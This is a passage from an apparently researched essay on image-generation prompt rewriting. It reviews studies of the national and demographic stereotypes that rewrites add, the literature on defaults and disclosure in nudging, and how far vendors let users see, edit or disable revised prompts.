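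Flattening was highest for Switzerland and the Nordic countries. Only 15% to 22% of the vocabulary for these contexts was distinctive, but words from the top ten appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. The rewriting steps kept adding the Alps, chalets and snow to prompts about Switzerland. They added snow, pines and birches to prompts about Finland, even when the subject was politics or advertising. Prompts about Saudi Arabia were given deserts, palms and thobes (long robes), and those about Egypt were given pyramids. DALL-E 3 revised the prompt "a person doing sports in Egypt" to describe someone running along the Nile with the pyramids in the background.

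Prompts for Finland and Switzerland were more repetitive than China's, while Romania's were among the least repetitive, along with those for the United States and Germany, so the pattern doesn't divide neatly between the West and everywhere else. The systems may instead treat American and British life as ordinary and fill prompts about other places with whatever is best known about them. The benchmark includes only one context from Sub-Saharan Africa, Cameroon, and none from Southeast Asia, so it can't show how the systems treat Southeast Asia or most of Sub-Saharan Africa.

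Some of the added words are also accurate. Much of Finland has snow for months, and a user who writes "in Finland" presumably wants the picture to look Finnish. The high spread is a better reason for concern, because a user making twenty pictures of modern Finland for a textbook would get snow or pine trees in most of them.

The latest version of *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* offers similar evidence. It examines 2,060 images, generated by DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, of people from 206 countries cooking, jogging, playing soccer, drinking coffee or working on a laptop. In 28.4% of the images, people wore traditional clothing, sometimes while playing sport. DALL-E 3's rewriting step had added the word "traditional" to 50.3% of the prompts behind its images of traditional clothing and 16.6% of its other prompts.

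This is a correlation, and an earlier version of the study shows its limits. In that version, 88% of the revised cooking prompts contained "traditional", compared with 4% of the soccer prompts. Yet 27% of the soccer images included someone in traditional clothing, so the image model must have added much of that clothing without the word in the prompt. In the cooking prompts, "traditional" may also have described the food.

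The study also found that software for checking pictures against prompts can give higher scores to stereotyped images. The language model GPT-4.1 mini scored how well the cooking images matched their prompt, which had not asked for traditional clothing. Images that showed it averaged 85.3 out of 100, and those that didn't averaged 76.4. A developer who tuned a rewriting step to raise such scores might make it add traditional clothing more often.

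### Does the rewrite change the picture?

A stereotyped prompt might make no difference if the image model would have drawn the same stereotype anyway. The WorldView team tested this with FLUX.2 Dev and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, two open models that have no separate rewriting step and so draw from exactly the text they receive.

The team gave each model the original prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, then the rewritten versions that GPT-Image-1.5 had returned. All other settings stayed the same. Another AI model described every picture, and the team calculated markedness and flattening from those descriptions. The same image model drew both pictures in each pair, so its biases affected both, and the difference between them should come from the rewrite.

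The rewrites raised markedness in all four countries with FLUX.2 and in all but India with Stable Diffusion XL, which already drew culturally marked pictures for India from the original prompts. Average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with Stable Diffusion XL and from 0.85 to 0.98 with FLUX.2. These averages are not comparable with the flattening scores for text. Some of the scores behind them exceed 1, which suggests that the team added the two shares here instead of averaging them.

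With FLUX.2, the word "jack", from "Union Jack", appeared in 12% of the descriptions of British pictures before the prompt rewrite and 40% afterwards. "Rain" appeared in none of them before and 9% afterwards, and "desert" went from 0% to 14% in the descriptions of Australian pictures.

This is good evidence that a rewrite can cause stereotyped pictures, but the average rise depends heavily on Britain. With FLUX.2, flattening rose from 0.85 to 1.29 for Britain but hardly changed for the United States. Without Britain, the average would have risen only from 0.85 to 0.88.

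The rewrites also removed some stereotypes. Unpaved ground appeared in 7% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of India before rewriting and in none afterwards. The rewrites replaced some of the imagery of rural poverty with marigolds and the Taj Mahal, which are also clichés, though perhaps less demeaning ones.

The main limit of this test is that it covers only four English-speaking contexts out of 31 and one rewriting model, GPT-5.4 nano. A smaller test for Switzerland separated the effect of writing in German, French or Italian from the effect of the rewrite. The rewrite again had an effect of its own, adding things like fondue and lederhosen, though lederhosen are more Bavarian than Swiss. For DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4, the only evidence is that the revised prompts and the pictures tended to share distinctive features.

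The test also lacks a comparison with a rewriting step that adds as much detail but avoids national symbols. It therefore shows only what this rewriting model did, and a developer might get a better result by giving the model different instructions.

### Job titles and what language models add to them

WorldView concerns places, while *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, first released in December 2025 and later revised, examines how language models affect the sex, age, ethnicity and appearance of people in pictures. It tested eight open image models on 1,024 prompts, made from 256 job titles in four forms: the title alone, the title with a trait (such as "male accountant"), the title with a trait and an activity, and a long description written by a language model.

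The long descriptions often contained details nobody had asked for. "A home health aide" became "a professional woman in her late 40s", and the agricultural scientist became a middle-aged man with a neatly trimmed beard.

The study scores skew so that a higher number means a less even mix of people. With the AI model InternVL3 labelling the people in the images, six of the image models scored as follows:

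| Image model | Reads prompts through a general language model | Job title alone | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | No | 0.773 | 0.861 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | No | 0.756 | 0.841 |
| FLUX-dev | No | 0.805 | 0.851 |
| FLUX-Kontext | No | 0.837 | 0.859 |
| SANA 1.5 | Yes | 0.845 | 0.878 |
| Qwen-Image | Yes | 0.848 | 0.881 |

Every model's pictures were more skewed when it was given the long descriptions. This is probably the study's most direct evidence about rewriting for quality, since the descriptions added lighting, clothing and camera style much as a commercial product might. The increase may be larger than users would see in practice. The benchmark has one long description per job, so if the aide is described as a woman, every picture made from that description should show a woman. A product that writes a new description for each request could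 vary them.

The study's main claim is that models that read prompts through a general language model are more skewed than those with older text encoders, which only convert the prompt into numbers. In the table, SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image fit this claim by small margins, but the result depends on which labeller is used. When GPT-4o labelled the images, FLUX-Kontext, which uses an older kind of encoder, scored 0.886, higher than SANA 1.5's 0.859. The models also differ in their training data and design, so the language model may not explain the gap.

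A better test is to compare each model with and without its system prompt. SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image both have one built in for their language models. Qwen-Image's is an instruction to describe the "color, shape, size, texture, quantity, text, and spatial relationships" of objects and the background, and it doesn't mention men, women or ethnicity. When the team removed the system prompts, average skew across the four traits fell from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA 1.5, although gender skew rose slightly in SANA 1.5. Even an instruction about shapes and colours can therefore affect who appears in a picture, but nearly all the skew remained without the system prompts.

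These models don't necessarily produce a revised prompt. In Qwen-Image, for example, the language model passes its internal representation of the request directly to the part that draws the image. To see what assumptions that representation might contain, researchers had the language model write out its version of the request as text and counted words such as "his", "elderly" and "Caucasian". The decoded text agreed with the demographics of the image 64% of the time. This suggests only a loose connection, since a guess between man and woman alone would be right about half the time. The text is also only a probe, and the image model may never receive those words.

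### FairPro

The same study proposes a correction called FairPro, which writes a new system prompt for every request. The language model first considers which stereotypes or cultural assumptions the standard system prompt might produce for that request, then writes a replacement. The image model draws the picture as usual. FairPro is meant to vary only what the user left open. For "a male art teacher", the pictures still showed men, but ethnicity, clothing and background varied more.

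For job titles alone, the study compared FairPro with simpler methods:

| Method | Qwen-Image skew | SANA 1.5 skew |
|---|---|---|
| Standard system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| One fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed fairness instruction made both models more skewed, so developers cannot assume that adding one sentence about diversity to a system prompt will work. Rewriting the user's prompt did little, perhaps because the rewrites were vague. One changed "a doctor" to "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which still doesn't specify the doctor's sex or ethnicity.

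FairPro takes about 1.6 seconds per request, which adds 5% to Qwen-Image's generation time and 23% to that of the faster SANA 1.5. With FairPro, Qwen-Image's pictures matched their prompts as well as before, but SANA 1.5's matched slightly less well. The method did little to reduce age skew, which fell only from 0.978 to 0.958 in Qwen-Image across all the prompts.

Even with FairPro, both models were much closer to the skewed end of the scale than to an even mix. The tests used present-day jobs and everyday activities. FairPro's instructions ask for "accurate" descriptions but don't tell the language model to check who took part in a historical event. Given the prompt "a German soldier from 1943", a language model looking for a "lack of diversity" could easily repeat Gemini's mistake. A developer would need to combine FairPro with something like the fact-checking step that Wan and colleagues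 tested.

### What the two scores take for granted

Calling FairPro an improvement depends on a value judgment. The study measures skew as distance from a uniform mix, in which every group appears equally often. It uses seven ethnic categories, so a set of pictures of doctors with no measured ethnic skew would be one-seventh Pacific Islander. This is the kind of equal draw that Conitzer and Leben criticized. The study acknowledges that the right distribution depends on context and treats the uniform mix as a simple reference point.

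The WorldView team documented that the systems reduce Finland to winter scenery, but they declined to set a target because they think the people of a country should have a say in how pictures portray it. This restraint seems sensible. A markedness of zero would be a poor goal, because "a living room in Finland" would then produce the same description as "a living room", which in these systems would probably look American.

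However, the team still had to make some judgments. Software can count the Swiss prompts that mention "fondue", but someone has to decide that this is a stereotype and not a reasonable detail. The scores also have no target, so a developer can't use them to decide when to stop. They can show that a rewriting step adds snow to 90% of its Finnish prompts, but not whether 40% would be acceptable.

### Rewriting without a diversity instruction

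Developers don't usually instruct their rewriting steps to choose people's demographics. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes an open image generator, calls a capable rewriting step "essential" and says it should translate the user's intent without adding content indiscriminately. That is a good rule for a request to "add a title", where the user probably has some idea of the wording. But someone who types "a firefighter" may have no intention about the firefighter's sex for the rewriting step to translate.

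*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) reproduces the instructions for another rewriting step, which require the language model to preserve everything the user asked for, including counts, actions, setting and style. A rewrite that makes the firefighter a forty-year-old man follows these instructions, because the user didn't ask for a particular sex or age. The study then checks the picture against the original prompt, which a male firefighter also satisfies. It also trains an image generator's text encoder to imitate the rewriting, so the generator no longer needs a separate rewriting step. Any assumptions about people could then carry over without a revised prompt for anyone to read.

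Two of WorldView's examples show how different these choices can be when the user names no country. Imagen 4 turned "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach. DALL-E 3 turned "a family" into an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, and Black, South Asian and Middle-Eastern children. The DALL-E 3 rewrite dates from January 2025, a year after Conitzer found that the diversity rule was no longer in ChatGPT's system prompt, so OpenAI's API apparently still added a mix of ancestries in at least some cases. That rewrite looks like deliberate policy, while Imagen 4's looks like an ordinary effort to add detail. But both specified details the user had left open, and a gay user who asked Imagen 4 for "a couple" might reasonably object to being given a man and a woman.

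Removing a diversity instruction therefore doesn't restore the user's original request. The rewriting step still adds people and places, but it now follows the language model's tendencies instead of a rule that somebody chose. This weakens the common objection that diversity instructions interfere with an otherwise neutral system. It doesn't show that any particular diversity instruction is good, and Gemini's inaccurate images of senators were still a worse error than adding a koala the user hadn't requested.

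A developer could instead tell the rewriting step to leave people's sex and ancestry alone, and to add national symbols only when the user asks for them. The image model would then make those choices. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) gave the same neutral prompts to four image generators and found that they shared many defaults, including a male politician and a thin woman trying on a dress.

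## Does telling people about a default weaken it?

A developer who adds "female" to some requests for pictures of firefighters may worry that announcing the rule would defeat it. Some users who saw the added word would delete it, and more of the pictures would show men. In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens raised a similar worry about defaults in general, which he thought "typically work best in the dark". *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews the experiments that have since tested this idea. In most of them, researchers gave everyone the same default and told only some participants about it.

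### How strong defaults are

Organ donation is the best-known example. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries where people count as donors unless they opt out with countries where they have to opt in. At least 86% of people counted as donors in every opt-out country, and at most 28% in any opt-in country. The difference in actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, they estimated 16.4 donors per million people with an opt-out rule and 14.1 without one. Doctors may hesitate to rely on a default, and families can object. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) also treats the consent rule as one factor among many.

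Someone who counts as a donor under an opt-out rule may never have thought about donating. Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment that comes closer to measuring a choice, because all 161 participants saw the question and could switch with a click. When donating was the default, 82% agreed to donate, compared with 42% when not donating was the default. With no default, 79% agreed. The opt-out default therefore made almost no difference, while under the opt-in default many people who would otherwise have agreed to donate did not.

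*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, an opt-out default raised the uptake of an option by 0.68 standard deviations compared with an opt-in default, or about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no choices. But results varied widely. Ten datasets showed no clear effect, and in two the default lowered uptake. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones.

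Jachimowicz and colleagues examined three explanations for why people stick with defaults. People may take a default as a recommendation from whoever set it, which the team calls endorsement. They may treat it as what they already have and see any change as a loss. Or they may keep it because switching takes effort.

Two trained raters judged how much each study's default looked like a recommendation, how much it looked like the status quo, and how much effort switching took. Defaults that looked more like a recommendation or the status quo had larger effects, but the effort of switching made no detectable difference. The studies hardly varied that effort, though, so it may still matter. Real policies sometimes vary it, as when Chile replaced an opt-out checkbox for organ donation with a notarized statement.

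### What survives the dispute over publication bias

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from all kinds of nudges and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results can be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got an average of 0.04.

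Mertens and colleagues class defaults as "structure" interventions, which change how a decision is arranged. The average effect for this category fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The data were about equally consistent with an effect and with no effect. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one.

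Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected to combining such different interventions in one average. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrections assume true effects are spread evenly on both sides of their average, so an average near zero implies that almost half of all nudges backfire. Yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. Either researchers left many failures unpublished or nudges seldom backfire, and the data don't show which. Among nudges that work in the intended direction, the corrected models still imply an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

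None of these figures is an estimate for defaults alone. The largest effect in the data came from a cafeteria serving bigger portions, which is very different from ticking a box in advance. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked the default studies for publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, although such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. More recent results are less encouraging. *Framing the Default* reports a weak or absent default effect in its two experiments, on changing jobs and taking medication. After a similar correction, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change.

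Defaults can have large effects, but the average effect is a poor guide to a new setting, so a developer can't assume that 27 points, or any other figure, applies to image prompts.

### Warning people about end-of-life choices

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about their medical care near death. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers with an average age of about 50. The paper gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another. For each of five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes, participants could accept the treatment to prolong life, decline it for the sake of comfort, or leave the decision to someone else.

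Half of the forms came with the life-prolonging answers already ticked, and the other half with the comfort answers ticked. Some participants learned about this before they started. The others learned afterwards, and everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments:

| When participants learned about the default | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Gap in points |
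|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| Told before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Told afterwards, then chose again | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

Loewenstein and colleagues found that the default still had an effect on people who were told about it. But the warning reduced the gap by about two fifths, and when each of the five treatments was analyzed separately, the effect among warned participants was statistically significant for only one.

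Most of that reduction came from people with the life-prolonging default. The warning raised the share choosing comfort by 11 points in that group, but by only 4 points among people with the comfort default. When the form asked about general goals, more than three quarters of participants in every group preferred comfort, so the warning seems mainly to have helped people reject a default that went against what they wanted.

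The warning also told participants that other people's forms had the opposite answers ticked, so nobody who read it could take the default as a recommendation. This may have caused some of the reduction in the default's effect, rather than awareness of the default itself. A company that announced a diversity rule would be openly making a recommendation, which might preserve more of the effect.

### Consumer choices and climate contributions

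Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) ran a long series of experiments to find out whether a company could tell consumers about a default meant to sway them without making it useless. They explain this aim in the American Marketing Association's *Managing Defaults*. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) lists the experiments' sample sizes, which ranged from 104 to 222 people.

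According to Michaelsen, the tasks included choosing food, agreeing to extra work for researchers and sharing personal data. Disclosure generally made no difference to what people chose. But in one experiment about fitting out an imaginary apartment, it made people less likely to choose luxury features, though no less likely to choose environmentally friendly ones. People may have seen the luxury default as a way for the seller to make more money.

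These choices cost participants little or nothing. Michaelsen singles out a 2018 experiment, also led by Hendrik Bruns, for its higher stakes. The 498 participants, students in Rotterdam and Hamburg, each received €10 and decided how much of it to give to a fund that buys and retires carbon emission permits. One group simply typed in an amount. The others saw a button for giving €8 and another for choosing a different amount, in some cases with a sentence about the default:

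| What participants saw | Participants | Average contribution | Gave exactly €8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 85 | €1.82 | 0% |
| €8 default | 171 | €2.95 | 12% |
| Default, with a note that it might influence them | 162 | €3.04 | 8% |
| Default, with a note that it was meant to raise contributions | 39 | €2.92 | 15% |
| Default, with both notes | 41 | €2.85 | 17% |

The default raised contributions by €1.13, and none of the notes significantly changed this effect. Participants who read the notes reported feeling no more angry or pressured than those who hadn't.

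But disclosure could have removed almost half of the default's effect without the experiment detecting it. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the note about influence, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from a decrease of €0.55 to an increase of €0.73. The estimates for the notes about purpose are even less precise, because only about 40 people read each one.

This experiment resembles a diversity rule more closely than the medical one does. Each student gave up something for a shared result that one person's contribution barely changes, just as one picture barely changes the overall mix.

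### When disclosure does change behaviour

Only one of the real-stakes experiments Michaelsen reviews found that disclosure weakened a default. Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög (2021) gave participants a 50-cent bonus and made donating part of it to charity the default. The share who donated fell from 62% to 50% when a message disclosed the default.

In other experiments, Yavor Paunov and colleagues repeatedly found that some disclosures made people more likely to accept a default, including the digital defaults in *Transparent by choice* (2022). The most common task in this literature is agreeing to answer extra survey questions without pay, and some of the disclosures told participants that accepting the default would help the researchers reach their goals. Michaelsen points out that people on paid survey sites depend on researchers to approve their work, so they may have read such a message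 as an instruction. In one of Paunov's experiments, the message alone had a larger effect than the default did. A company can't expect a notice about words added to a prompt to increase acceptance in this way.

In the most comprehensive estimate so far, Bruns and colleagues (2025) combined 23 publications covering 15,855 participants and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. A difference of that size would raise the share of people making a given choice from 50% to about 55%. About 88% of the effects in the analysis came from defaults, so the result applies more to defaults than to nudges in general.

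The small advantage is probably not real. Two corrections for publication bias turned it into a disadvantage of less than 0.1 that was indistinguishable from zero, though a third raised it to 0.40. Preregistered tests, in which researchers commit to their analysis in advance, averaged 0.04. The advantage also disappeared in the subset of studies that included a group with no nudge. For environmental choices, the difference was 0.01, with a narrow range around it.

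Bovens' prediction of a large loss therefore looks wrong for the choices researchers have tested. Those choices cover a narrow range, since only two of the 117 effects came from real-world settings and most of the rest came from online studies with little at stake.

Many participants also don't take in the disclosures. In several studies that Michaelsen cites, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the message. If half of the participants missed the disclosure, it is less surprising that average behavior barely changes. A few studies suggest that people who understood the disclosure behaved much like everyone else, but most studies didn't check.

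### Trust depends on when people find out

Telling people about a default in advance seems to lose little goodwill. Bruns and colleagues found no significant average effect on how people saw the nudge or its source, or on how satisfied they were with their choice. However, one individual study found that disclosure made people feel slightly more manipulated. Another found that it made them feel more deceived, but that result failed to replicate.

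Michaelsen reports two experiments, one by Steffel and colleagues and one of his own, in which participants thought less of whoever had set a default when they learned about it only after choosing. DALL-E 2's users also found out only afterwards that OpenAI was changing their prompts. The defaults in the experiments were harmless and produced no obviously wrong results, so the reaction to something like Gemini's images of senators would probably be stronger.

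People generally prefer open nudges to hidden ones in surveys that describe nudges without asking anyone to make a choice. Michaelsen warns that these surveys often compare different policies, such as automatically enrolling employees in a medical plan with informing them about its benefits. Some respondents may have disliked automatic enrolment itself.

### What changes when the default is a rewritten prompt

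In these experiments, even an undisclosed default was usually visible on the screen. In one study, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out. In two others, about a third of participants noticed that the researchers had preselected an option, rising to almost 60% with a disclosure. Participants could also change the preselected answer. The experiments therefore compare a default that people may notice with one they have been told about.

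None of the three explanations for default effects applies to a word added by hidden rewriting. Users can't take a word they don't see as a recommendation or feel attached to it, and they have no setting that would be too much trouble to change. The word takes effect because they have no chance to refuse it. In this respect, hidden rewriting is more like the organ donation registers, where some people count as donors without knowing about the rule, than like any of the disclosure experiments.

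Users do see the finished picture, however, so the usual explanations for default effects could apply to it. A user with no particular firefighter in mind may keep the first acceptable picture because it is already there and generating another would take time. If so, the hidden word determines which picture gets this advantage. This is plausible, but the default experiments didn't test it.

The experiments are more useful for predicting what would happen if a developer showed users the revised prompt and let them edit it. In the earlier example, adding "female" to half of all firefighter requests raised the share of women from 3% to 51.5%. If users remove the word in a share k of the cases where it appears, the share becomes

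0.5(1 − k) + 0.03 × [1 − 0.5(1 − k)].

The share falls to about 42% if users remove the word one time in five, 27% if they remove it half the time, and 8% if they remove it nine times in ten.

A developer can't estimate k from the finding that disclosure barely weakens defaults, because that finding comes from comparing people who could all reject the default, whether or not they read a notice. A developer who moves from hidden to editable rewriting adds both the notice and the ability to refuse, and the ability to refuse may matter much more. In the climate experiment, 88% of the students who saw the default without a note gave some amount other than €8. But they had money to lose, and a user who leaves "female" in a prompt usually doesn't, so k could be much lower than 88%.

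Users can already ask for "a male firefighter", and they still could if a developer announced the rule without adding an edit button. The experiments give little reason to think the announcement would lead many more users to do so. The results therefore don't support keeping the rule secret, even for a developer who cares only about the mix of people in the pictures.

What users originally wanted probably affects how many of them would remove the word. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, concludes that a nudge's success depends partly on whether people already wanted the option and isn't determined by disclosure. Loewenstein's results fit this. Chew (2023), a conference poster and much weaker evidence, links disclosure of a default to reactance, the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose.

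Someone who needs a picture of any firefighter for a safety leaflet may leave the added word in, but someone illustrating a story about her father will take it out, and should, because it doesn't fit what she meant. A fall in the share of women therefore doesn't always mean the correction has failed.

Users might resist more than the participants did, for two reasons. Michaelsen notes that the few real-world studies concern uncontroversial behaviour, such as choosing healthier food. The race and sex of people in generated pictures, by contrast, became a political dispute in 2024. Endorsement also depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them, so a user who suspects a company's motives might delete a word because the company recommends it.

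Repetition might instead preserve the correction. The experiments typically asked for one decision or a few, while a regular user could see the same notice hundreds of times and stop reading it. The notice would then no longer inform that user.

Neither Michaelsen nor Bruns and colleagues describe an experiment on rewritten prompts. Bruns and colleagues stopped collecting studies in July 2024, so they would have missed anything newer. Researchers could test the effect of disclosure by randomly assigning users to hidden rewriting, a notice alone, or a notice with an editable prompt, and counting the people in the pictures each group kept. A fourth group with an editable prompt but no notice would separate the effect of telling people from the effect of letting them refuse.

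## Letting users see, edit and switch off the rewrite

Hidden rewriting can also make it harder for people to get the picture they have in mind. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023 they showed each of 1,893 participants one of 15 pictures and gave them up to 25 minutes to try to reproduce it with at least ten prompts. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best attempt was in the top fifth.

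The team randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting by GPT-4, or to DALL-E 3 with most of the rewriting suppressed. No participant knew that software might change their prompts.

### What users lost when copying a picture

Jahani and colleagues measured how closely each generated picture matched the target by using the model CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between their embeddings, so identical pictures score 1. They generated ten pictures for every prompt and averaged the scores. A second measure, designed to agree better with human judgments of similarity, gave consistent results.

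DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users when the team suppressed the rewriting, but only 0.0069 higher when GPT-4 rewrote their prompts as usual. Rewriting therefore erased

(0.0164 − 0.0069) / 0.0164 ≈ 58%

of the newer model's gain, with a 95% interval from 40% to 76%. The gain itself was modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, so rewriting cost users roughly 0.11 standard deviations.

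Rewriting may have kept people from benefiting from adapting their prompts to the newer model. When the team ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, the scores rose by 0.0084. The rest of the newer model's gain, about 0.008, came from DALL-E 3 users adapting their prompts, which were 24% longer on average. People whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote gained 0.0069 in total, slightly less than the 0.0084 from the new model alone. The estimates are too imprecise to show which of those two gains is larger, but rewriting seems to have cancelled most of the benefit of adapting.

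Trial and error works when a user can change a word and see what it does. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *For Dalle-3 API users. Automatic prompt modification is a deep rabbit hole!*, a developer describes sending DALL-E 3 the prompt "images of toys" three times. GPT-4 rewrote it differently each time, as a children's room guarded by a toy robot, a playroom with a train running around it, and a collection of toys on a pale surface. A user who had changed one word between those attempts could not have told whether the word or the rewrite changed the image.

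The team could not turn the rewriting off completely. They added a hidden message telling GPT-4 to leave each prompt unchanged, but it still altered some of them. The experiment therefore compared more rewriting with less, and the true loss from rewriting may be more than 58% of the gain. No group could see the revised prompts, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss users would have avoided if they could have read or edited them.

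### When the user has no exact picture in mind

Copying a picture is an unusually hard test for rewriting. GPT-4 can spell out what a prompt implies, but it can't see the picture the user is trying to copy, so almost any detail it adds will be wrong. By contrast, someone who types "a firefighter" may not have decided on the details. This result is compatible with OpenAI's own tests, in which rewriting helped DALL-E 3 draw what short prompts asked for.

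In the latest version of their paper, Jahani and colleagues add an experiment on a more open task. In mid-2025, 1,857 people designed logos from short briefs, such as one for a family-owned brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. No logo was the right answer, so a language model compared pairs of them and chose the better one, nearly 21 million times. The team converted the results into a strength score β for each logo. In the standard version of this method, logo A beats logo B with probability

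1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

DALL-E 3's logos scored 0.81 higher than DALL-E 2's without the usual prompt rewriting and 0.83 higher with it. At those scores, an average DALL-E 3 logo would beat an average DALL-E 2 logo about 69% of the time without rewriting and 70% with it.

Jahani and colleagues describe this as a modest improvement. But they estimate the increase in the gain at 3.2%, with an interval from −5.6% to 12.1%, so the data are consistent with a small loss as well as a small benefit. The judging was also imprecise. People who compared about 19,000 pairs often disagreed with one another, and a language model might favour the kind of detail that another language model adds.

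The two experiments suggest that rewriting hurts users who have a precise aim and does little harm to those who don't. That is a good argument for an off switch, because only the user knows which group they are in.

Neither experiment measured who appeared in the pictures. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article critical of diversity instructions, rightly warns readers not to blame those instructions for the 58%.

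### Five kinds of openness

A company can give a general notice that it rewrites prompts, publish the rewriting rule, show each user the revised prompt, let the user edit it before the model generates an image, or let the user switch rewriting off. It can offer some of these options without the others.

Suppose a rule adds "female" to half of all requests for a firefighter. Users who have read the rule still don't know whether it affected their own picture. Seeing "a female firefighter" in the revised prompt would show them that it did, but without the rule, they couldn't tell whether the software adds the word to half of all requests or to every one. They would have to repeat the request several times to find out. If the word appeared five times in a row, they could be fairly sure the share was above half, because a 50% rule would do that only about 3% of the time.

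Editing the rewrite and switching it off solve different problems. An edit box suits a user who likes the lighting the rewrite added but not the person it added. An off switch suits someone who often writes careful prompts and doesn't want to check each rewrite. Neither is much use to people who don't know that their prompts are being rewritten.

### What companies let people do

OpenAI's guide *Image generation* describes two ways for developers to request a picture. They can send a prompt directly to the image model or go through a language model that can hold a conversation and edit the picture over several turns. The language model revises the prompt automatically, and OpenAI returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt". In the guide's example, a developer requests a tabby cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf, and the language model adds that both animals are "cute and friendly".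 The guide doesn't mention a way to turn off this revision.

According to OpenAI's *Images*, the current GPT image models do not return a revised prompt on the direct route. Either nothing rewrites the prompt or OpenAI doesn't show the result. A developer who wants the user's exact words to reach the image model would probably choose this route, but without a returned prompt, the developer can't confirm that the words arrive unchanged.

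Microsoft's DALL-E 3 service didn't let developers switch off prompt rewriting, but it did let them read every revised prompt. Microsoft said the aim was "more diverse and higher-quality images". A reader could easily take "diverse" to mean varied compositions, especially as the example was a watercolour of the Seattle skyline to which the rewrite added Mount Rainier. The notice was accurate, but many readers wouldn't have learned from it that the software might choose the ancestry of a person in an image.

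Google offered more control with Imagen. Its *Use prompt rewriter* describes a setting that let developers turn rewriting off, and a box in Google's web console where people could generate a longer prompt and edit it before requesting the picture. Google warned that turning the rewriter off might reduce quality, but for the fast version of Imagen 4 it warned that rewriting could spoil complex prompts and advised developers to turn it off if this happened. Google's *Turn the prompt rewriter off* explains a similar switch for Veo, its video generator.

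Imagen returned the revised prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. People who write long prompts are the most likely to want something specific, so they had the most reason to check for changes. Google didn't say whether it left longer prompts unchanged or rewrote them without showing the new text.

Google then scheduled all Imagen models to shut down from 17 August 2026 and told developers to move to Gemini's image models. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* lists what happens to settings such as the picture's shape and file format, but includes no replacement for the rewriter switch. Developers who moved seem to have lost the most direct override Google had given them.

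The image-generation company Ideogram lets users switch off its rewriting feature, Magic Prompt, in the app, where it is on by default. Ideogram's *Image Settings* tells users to turn it off when they want the model to follow their exact words. Developers can also request the expanded prompt by itself and inspect it before paying for an image.

The table compares these products. "Unclear" means that the company's guides do not settle the matter.

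| Product | Shows the revised prompt | Allows editing before generation | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through a language model | Yes, to developers | Unclear | None mentioned |
| OpenAI, direct to the image model | No | Unclear | Unclear whether there is any rewriting |
| ChatGPT app | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft's DALL-E 3 service, retired in March 2026 | Yes, to developers | No | No |
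| Google Imagen | Yes, for prompts under 30 words | Yes, in the web console | Yes |
| Google Veo | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Google's Gemini image models | Unclear | Unclear | None listed in the migration guide |
| Ideogram | Yes, through a separate request by developers | Yes, for developers | Yes, in the app for most of Ideogram's own models |

All of these companies give general notice of the rewriting, at least to people who read technical guides. None of the guides includes the full rule that the rewriting model follows. John Carmack asked companies to publish that rule after Google's pause, but this remains the rarest kind of disclosure.

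A company can also withdraw access. Researchers could once read the revised prompts from xAI, the maker of Grok, but no longer can. The WorldView audit depended on reading revised prompts, so nobody could run the same kind of audit on a product that returns only pictures.

### Developers see more than users

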